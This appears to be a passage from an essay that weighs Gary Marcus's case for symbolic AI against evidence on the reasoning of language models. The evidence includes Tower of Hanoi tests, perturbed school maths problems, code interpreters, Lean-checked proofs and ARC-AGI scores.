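Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this and three other puzzles to test models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255. In every puzzle, the accuracy of all the reasoning models fell to near zero beyond some size. As they approached that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their 64,000 tokens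 left. Giving them the algorithm made almost no difference.

Shojaee and colleagues cite *The Algebraic Mind* when they call for more research into whether such models can manipulate symbols. The results fit Marcus's argument about multiplication, because a program with the right rule would work for eight disks as well as for five.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the tests. It made three main objections:

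- Some items had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and with six or more pairs and room for three it can't be done.
- Models sometimes stopped on purpose. One wrote out part of a Hanoi solution and then said that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.
- Models could solve the puzzle in another format. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

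The objection about unsolvable items is correct, but it doesn't explain the other failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically made an illegal move around the fifth. The models weren't running out of tokens either. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, nine disks take about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit. A model that can write the program has learned the method or memorised a standard textbook exercise, but carrying out 32,767 moves is a different task.

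Slips could explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help, although this failure looks especially bad for them. A person who already knows how to multiply doesn't make fewer slips after rereading the instructions. It is harder to explain by slips why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten. A system carrying out the standard method should therefore get equally far in both, apart from chance, so the larger puzzle probably changed how the model approached the task.

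These models date from early 2025, so the puzzle size at which they failed is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The arithmetic still applies to any model that has to write every move in one answer. To have an even chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle, such a model can make no more than about one uncorrected error per 1,500 moves.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Their system works as follows:

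1. A fresh copy of the model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It has to give only the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards the answer if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. Other copies answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
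4. The system passes the winning position to the next step.

If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With one error in 1,000 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. For the full puzzle, the formula gives:

| Errors by a single copy | Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
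|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 votes | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 votes | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 votes | 99.9% |

Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

This is good evidence about the kind of error the model makes. The network in Marcus's copying task generally gave the same wrong answer, so a vote among such networks would have chosen that answer. GPT-4.1-mini could apply the strategy to almost any position and made occasional mistakes. However, the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed each winning position to the next copy. The experiment shows that a reliable process can be built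 from unreliable steps, but not that a language model would organise such a process itself.

### Small changes to games and passages

In his 2018 critique *Deep Learning*, Marcus described several networks that did well until someone changed a minor detail. One had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall of bricks. It failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or added a wall in the middle of the screen. In another study, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 models that answered questions about short passages. Adding a distracting sentence to each passage reduced average accuracy from 75 to 36 per cent.

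Marcus attributed such failures to the limit on generalisation he had described in 1998. He argued that a small change would not make a network fail if it had really learned what a paddle or a wall was.

### School problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made this criticism easier to test. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of every question. In other tests they added clauses that made a question harder, or a clause that was supposed to be irrelevant. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the 25 models:

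| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more necessary clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models don't reason logically but try to reproduce steps from their training data.

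The results for new names and numbers are weak support for this. Changing the names had little effect on average accuracy, as one would expect if the models treated a name as a value that can be swapped. Changing the numbers mattered more, but new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. An ICLR Blogposts article notes that one template replaced an original total of 62 with totals between 100 and 500, and estimates that this would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on that template by 4.5 percentage points even if it reasoned perfectly. The variation between sets of questions is also unsurprising, since a model with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would usually score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100.

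Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open models. They found a statistically significant change in only eight, and larger numbers in the questions accounted for some of those changes. The remaining problems differed between models. Some models seemed to have trouble with arithmetic, others with tracking which value belonged to which object. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove a model is unaffected, especially with only 100 original questions, but the study undermines the claim that all language models share one flaw.

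The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops, which chance and harder arithmetic can't explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation, that many of the clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released this part of their data, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 such clauses. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed large drops on the full set. The study then used GPT-5.5 to filter out clauses that a sensible reader might take into account, which left 117 classified as irrelevant. On those, the three models lost at most two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

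Ambiguity is a good explanation for some clauses. If a basketball question mentions that three baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, a reader may reasonably change the total. But the judge was a language model, so it could also have removed the clauses most likely to mislead language models. A second model judging the same clauses kept 36 per cent of them instead of 12, though the drops were again too small to distinguish from zero.

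Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study either. One question gave current prices, mentioned that they had been 10 per cent lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90. The 2026 results suggest that newer models mostly avoid such mistakes in school problems.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

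By November 2026, AI had helped make computer-verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* tests whether the same generation of models can answer easy questions every time. Its 544 questions are divided into 136 groups of four. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

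Kelly and colleagues gave each question to each model six times. From the results they calculated each model's chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

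These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Most of the mistakes also have little to do with rules. About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by overlooking an object partly hidden behind another. A model that misses an object will give the wrong total even if it counts correctly.

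On mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent on the strict measure. Writing out a lot of reasoning instead of a little raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on these tasks from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but raised its score on vision tasks only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent.

### A missing rule or a slip

People also make mistakes on these questions. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each group to four people, who had pen and paper but no calculator and answered correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of the four got right. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four people missed a letter or added one, but nobody would conclude from this that they didn't know what a capital letter was.

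Perfect accuracy is therefore too strict a test of whether someone has a rule, and Marcus's comparison with a calculator would count against people too. Linguists make the same allowance when they separate what speakers know from how well they perform. If defenders of symbols explain human errors in this way, they can't treat every error as proof that a network has no rule.

Some of the models' errors are plainly slips. Kelly and colleagues found 132 wrong answers, mostly from the smallest models, in which a model had made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different one.

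Other errors are concentrated on particular questions. If a model that answers correctly 97 per cent of the time on a single try made errors independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in this way. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

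Models that failed one question in a group seldom failed the others, although a model with no rule for the skill should fail them all. Among the 12 best models, in most groups with any failure, the model had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three versions together accounted for 11. These models have the skill, but some detail of the picture or wording regularly prevents them from using it.

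In a picture, the detail may be hard to see. The 8 per cent of wrong answers in which a model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle are better evidence for Marcus. In some of these, Kelly and colleagues had changed a crucial condition in a well-known riddle, and the model gave the textbook answer anyway. People also fall for altered riddles, though nobody has measured how often they fall for these ones. But a system that applied its rules in the same way to familiar and unfamiliar cases would not make this mistake. Voting among copies of a model does not correct it if they have all memorised the same riddle.

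## Hybrid systems and what counts as symbolic, 2018 to 2026

The language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks relied on ordinary software to count their votes and pass each position on. Marcus has long argued that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic programs in some way like this. Many AI products now run code, which Marcus says proves him right, but whether it does depends on what counts as a hybrid.

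### Marcus's four steps

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, described four steps towards "robust" AI, by which he meant systems that apply what they know reliably, even in unfamiliar circumstances:

1. **Hybrid architecture.** The system combines learning from large amounts of data with operations over variables.
2. **Knowledge.** It has a large store of general facts, many of them about causes, such as that liquid usually escapes from a broken bottle. It learns most of these but starts with basic frameworks for time, space and causality.
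3. **Reasoning.** It draws conclusions from general facts, so it doesn't have to memorise every case.
4. **Cognitive models.** It keeps a record of particular people and things and updates it as they change.

Marcus asked GPT-2 where someone's clothes were after they had been left at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked up. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". The answer was a place, as the question required, but it showed that GPT-2 had not kept track of the clothes.

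Cyc, a symbolic system that Doug Lenat began in 1984, could work out what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* knew and intended at each point in the story, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. Marcus wanted a system that could build a model of a story from the text itself and then reason about it.

Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". Later language models answer easy questions far more reliably, but this doesn't refute him, because they may have developed such internal models in training, a possibility he allowed for. He wrote that if the parts of a successful network mapped onto variables, bindings and operations, that would be a victory for symbols as well as for networks, whatever its designers intended, but if none did, it would be a defeat for symbols. The binding mechanisms in trained language models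 partly match the first case.

### Hinton, Sutton and Bengio

Hinton thought the search for symbols in the mind was a mistake. In a 2015 talk he compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once believed light must travel through, because the other waves they knew, such as sound, travel through something. He thought researchers had made the same kind of error about thinking, by drawing an analogy with the only systems they knew that had the right properties.

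In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) recalls a 2018 speech in which Hinton compared hybrid systems to petrol engines with some electricity added, and said it was more sensible to build an electric car. Hinton's reason was that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside".

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that general methods exploiting more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Scientific American reports that he has since called adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element "probably a mistake". Marcus objected in 2020 that Sutton's examples, such as board games and speech recognition, were narrow tasks. Language models have weakened that objection, because they can hold a conversation, which is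 not a narrow task.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, was closer to Marcus. They disagreed less about what a reasoning system should do than about how to build one. In 2019 Bengio proposed "system 2 deep learning", named after psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. TechTalks' *The case for hybrid artificial intelligence* (2020) describes it as a new generation of networks that could handle causes and new combinations. After debating Marcus in December 2019, Bengio wrote that he expected networks to achieve the symbol-like computation that people may perform, but by very different means from classical AI. These networks would share human limits, such as managing only a few levels of recursion. They would also learn, cope with uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches that slow classical programs.

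### The 2022 exchange in Noema

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the fullest case for learned symbols in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), published in Noema magazine. They accept that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols but deny that designers have to build this ability in.

They argue that people acquired symbols through culture. Our ancestors gradually invented words, maps and rituals to coordinate their activities, and the calculations we do in our heads come from these public practices. If people can learn to use symbols from others, a network might learn to use them from enough examples.

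Browning and LeCun also think a hand-built symbolic module would do harm. Backpropagation needs operations whose results change smoothly with the weights, and a module that swaps one discrete token for another doesn't work this way. It would also force all reasoning through a bottleneck and could prevent the network from finding better solutions than its programmers had thought of.

Browning and LeCun admitted that networks were still unreliable with symbols. Asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They regarded such failures as problems that networks would overcome, as they had overcome earlier ones. They didn't want research on hybrids to stop, but pointed out that hybrids had existed since the 1980s and had often done much worse than networks.

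In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, published in the same magazine, Marcus replied that they had confused how a system came to manipulate symbols with whether it manipulates them now. He wrote that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." He had never said that learning symbols was impossible, only that it was unlikely, and he denied that symbols always prevent gradual learning. He also saw the essay as a retreat, because LeCun had dismissed his earlier defence of hybrids as "mostly wrong".

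Marcus then sorted systems into those with symbol-manipulation built in, those that can acquire it with suitable training, and those that can't. He put the deep learning systems of 2022 in the last group, partly because even Minerva, a large model trained for mathematics, had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. He also cited his experiments with infants, which have since failed to replicate.

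Marcus's definition makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against hybrids. If a transformer learned to bind variables from text alone, Marcus could call it a learned hybrid, even though its designers followed Hinton's advice and put no symbolic program inside it. The disagreement about how to build AI is therefore clearer when framed as a question about where the explicit symbolic operations are.

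### Where the symbols are

There are at least four possible arrangements:

| Where the symbols are | Example | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the input and output | A language model that reads and writes text | All the processing in between |
| In code that the network writes and a computer runs | OpenAI's o3 with the programming language Python | Chooses a method and writes the program |
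| In an outside program that searches over or checks the network's answers | AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go player | Suggests moves and judges positions |
| Inside the network's own design | A transformer with built-in tensor products | Learns what to bind and when |

A language model that writes out its reasoning belongs in the first row, because no separate program operates on that text. Marcus doesn't treat symbols of this kind as evidence for his view, since he thinks all current systems use them.

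AlphaGo searches a tree of possible moves and uses neural networks to estimate which branches are promising. Marcus notes that the networks play worse without the search. He also cites a transformer with Smolensky's tensor products built in, which did better than a standard transformer on a set of mathematics problems.

The last arrangement is closest to the account in *The Algebraic Mind*, because the operations over variables are part of the reasoning system itself. Most of the recent successes Marcus cites belong in the second and third rows.

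### o3 and Grok 4

In July 2025, Marcus argued that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had "accidentally vindicated" hybrid systems. In 2023, OpenAI had introduced a *code interpreter*, which lets a language model write a Python program, run it and read the result. Marcus pointed out that this is the "putting programs inside" that Hinton had warned against. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, agrees that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic by the accepted definition.

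One of Marcus's examples is a five-by-five crossword. ChatGPT, apparently without running code, reported that the fourth word down was "REACT" when the letters in that column spelled "RCRCT". With code, o3 could produce a grid in which every row and column was a word. He also cited the charts xAI published with its Grok 4 model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, access to tools raised scores dramatically, while gains from more computing power alone were tapering off.

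Some of xAI's other charts are weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* points out that xAI should not have included a Python setting for two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, because contestants are supposed to work by hand. A program can sometimes try every possibility in a problem that requires an insight on paper, so part of the improvement may come from an easier task.

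A more basic reply is that using a tool is not the same as having one built in. People multiply more accurately with a calculator, but that does not show that their brains contain one. Marcus says that OpenAI built the ability in rather than leaving the model to learn it. This is true of the connection to Python, but the network still has to learn when to use Python and what code to write.

A code interpreter is a good way to avoid slips in a long multiplication, but it doesn't keep a network from learning the wrong generalisation. In Marcus's four-digit copying task, for example, Python will run a program that copies all four digits or one whose output always ends in 0. The interpreter guarantees that the chosen rule applies to every input, but the network has to choose the rule.

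Marcus warns that the system writing the code still depends heavily on similarity to its training examples, so the code may be wrong when a problem is unfamiliar. He also doubts that "bolting" an interpreter onto a language model is the right kind of hybrid.

The success of code interpreters supports Marcus's 2020 claim that engineers should keep symbolic programs among their tools, but it provides little evidence about whether networks or people represent variables internally. If anything, the ability to write good code counts in the networks' favour. A program that doubles any number is a written algebraic rule, so a model that can write correct new programs of this kind can at least express such rules.

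### Claude Code

In April 2026 Marcus made the stronger claim that Claude Code, the software that lets Anthropic's language models work as programmers, is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling (the use of larger models and more data). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written after the source code leaked, he pointed to a central piece of 3,167 lines. Much of it is a set of IF-THEN rules with 486 branches, nested up to 12 levels deep, which he thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once. In a post on X that May, Marcus (2026) counted "53 symbolic tools" and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called Claude Code's success a complete vindication.

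This software supplies some of what Marcus thought networks lacked. Osmani explains in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a model can work directly only on what fits into its input, so it keeps its other work in files. Git, which records successive versions of files, lets the model undo mistakes. A file holds exactly what the model wrote until something changes it, much like the registers Marcus proposed for the brain.

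The number of lines of code, however, is poor evidence that a system is a hybrid. Marcus wrote in 2020 that symbolic operations underlie nearly all software, including the programs that run neural networks. If ordinary code around a network is enough to make a hybrid, then every network run on a computer is a hybrid, including those he criticised in 1998.

Changing the software while keeping the same model is more informative. Symbolica, an AI company, did this in *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), using 350 lines of Python to let models work on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by writing and running code. This raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 10 percentage points and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 20. The surrounding software clearly matters, but how much it helps depends on the model. To show that it matters more than scaling, someone would have to run Claude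 Code with a much weaker model and find that Claude Code kept most of its ability.

### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

Mathematics is a good test of these arrangements because the symbolic part can be a separate program with a clear job. *Lean*, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An AI system can use it to guide the search for a proof, to grade attempts during training, or only to check the finished proof.

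In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024), a network generates candidates for the next step of a proof in Lean, and a search program explores the most promising ones. Lean rejects invalid steps, and the network trains on the successful proofs. AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. This was a silver-medal score, although people had translated the problems into formal language and some solutions took days. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, presented the two systems as the way forward.

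A year later, language models did better without Lean. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the students, with no internet access or mathematical software. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher. Willison (2025) confirms that neither company's model used Lean, and quotes an OpenAI researcher saying the company had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest.

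These models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so they had symbols only in their input and output. This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need an outside symbolic program to reason at this level. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result is little evidence of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. That objection doesn't affect the evidence that a network can reason at this level without an outside symbolic program.

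The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* notes that the companies may still have used symbolic verifiers in training. Marcus complained in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither had revealed much about its methods. If they did use verifiers this way, a symbolic program helped train the networks but did not solve the problems for them. Marcus and his critics had disagreed about such a case in 1999, when he argued that a network trained by a rule-following teacher was part of a rule-following system.

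In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems much harder than those in olympiads. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (2026) called the result "clearly impressive". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, so confidence in it did not depend on proof-checking software.

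In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof and that Lean has formally checked it. According to OpenAI, the agents took about 88 hours to reach their solution, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17. Lean therefore confirmed an argument that was already complete, though the agents may have used other programs for smaller calculations while working on it.

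The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on related problems with the help of AI. They published papers with Lean versions that anyone can check by machine, according to The Next Web. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that their work builds on a programme started by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Lean versions confirm the results, but a finished formal proof doesn't show whether the checker also helped to find it.

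Marcus could call OpenAI's whole operation a hybrid, since ordinary software coordinated the agents and Lean, a symbolic program, checked their work. But the software that passes messages between agents contains no mathematics. And networks did the abstract reasoning, whereas in 2018 Marcus expected symbols to play a vital part in it.

The check is still valuable because a proof with thousands of steps fails if one is wrong, and Lean can find that step however convincing the text around it is. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), continue to argue that large networks have persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. A proof checker addresses that problem directly, but only in fields where people have agreed on exact rules of inference.

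### A symbolic program without a network

Chollet's ARC puzzles test whether a system can find a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and one from after. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, but all the rules use basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness. People take a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

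In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger wanted to see how far a program could get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, looks for a short program that reproduces the examples, because a short program is more likely to have captured the rule than a long one that lists the examples' details. It makes random changes to candidate programs and keeps the better ones, while hand-written pattern-matchers suggest what to try.

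AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public test of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, which means that it solved 16 of 120. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, so a dollar would pay for more than 28,000. Language models do far better:

| System | Test set | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, symbols only | Public | 13.33 |
| NVARC, neural, winner of the 2025 contest | Private | 24.03 |
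| AlexNot and NVARC together | Contest leaderboard | 31.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Symbolica's software | Public | 85.28 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC Prize's verified result | 95.8 |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

These scores are not strictly comparable. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that anyone can see the public puzzles, so developers can adjust their systems to them and models may have been trained on them. Outsiders may have had limited access to the semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize uses for its leaderboards, and no outsider has seen the private ones.

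Case and Danger say AlexNot is on a par with the top three contest entries of 2025, which scored between 12.64 and 24.03 per cent on the private puzzles, according to ARC Prize. With only 120 puzzles, chance could move AlexNot's score by about six points either way, so it is probably behind the winner and can't be ranked against the other two. The different test sets also make it hard to say how much AlexNot added to NVARC, but they can't plausibly explain the gap of more than 70 points between AlexNot and the best language models.

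Building symbols into the network has not closed this gap either. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a system that represents programs as vectors and combines them using operations from the same family as Plate's holographic codes. The system solved 3.5 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in the first, easier version of ARC.

AlexNot's advantages are that it is cheap and that people can read every program it finds. Case and Danger see it as evidence that symbolic search can make reasoning cheaper and easier to check, though they do not want AI to return to symbols alone. They propose that language models could write more of their knowledge as programs of this kind. A model would then have to find each rule only once, and an ordinary computer could apply it from then on.
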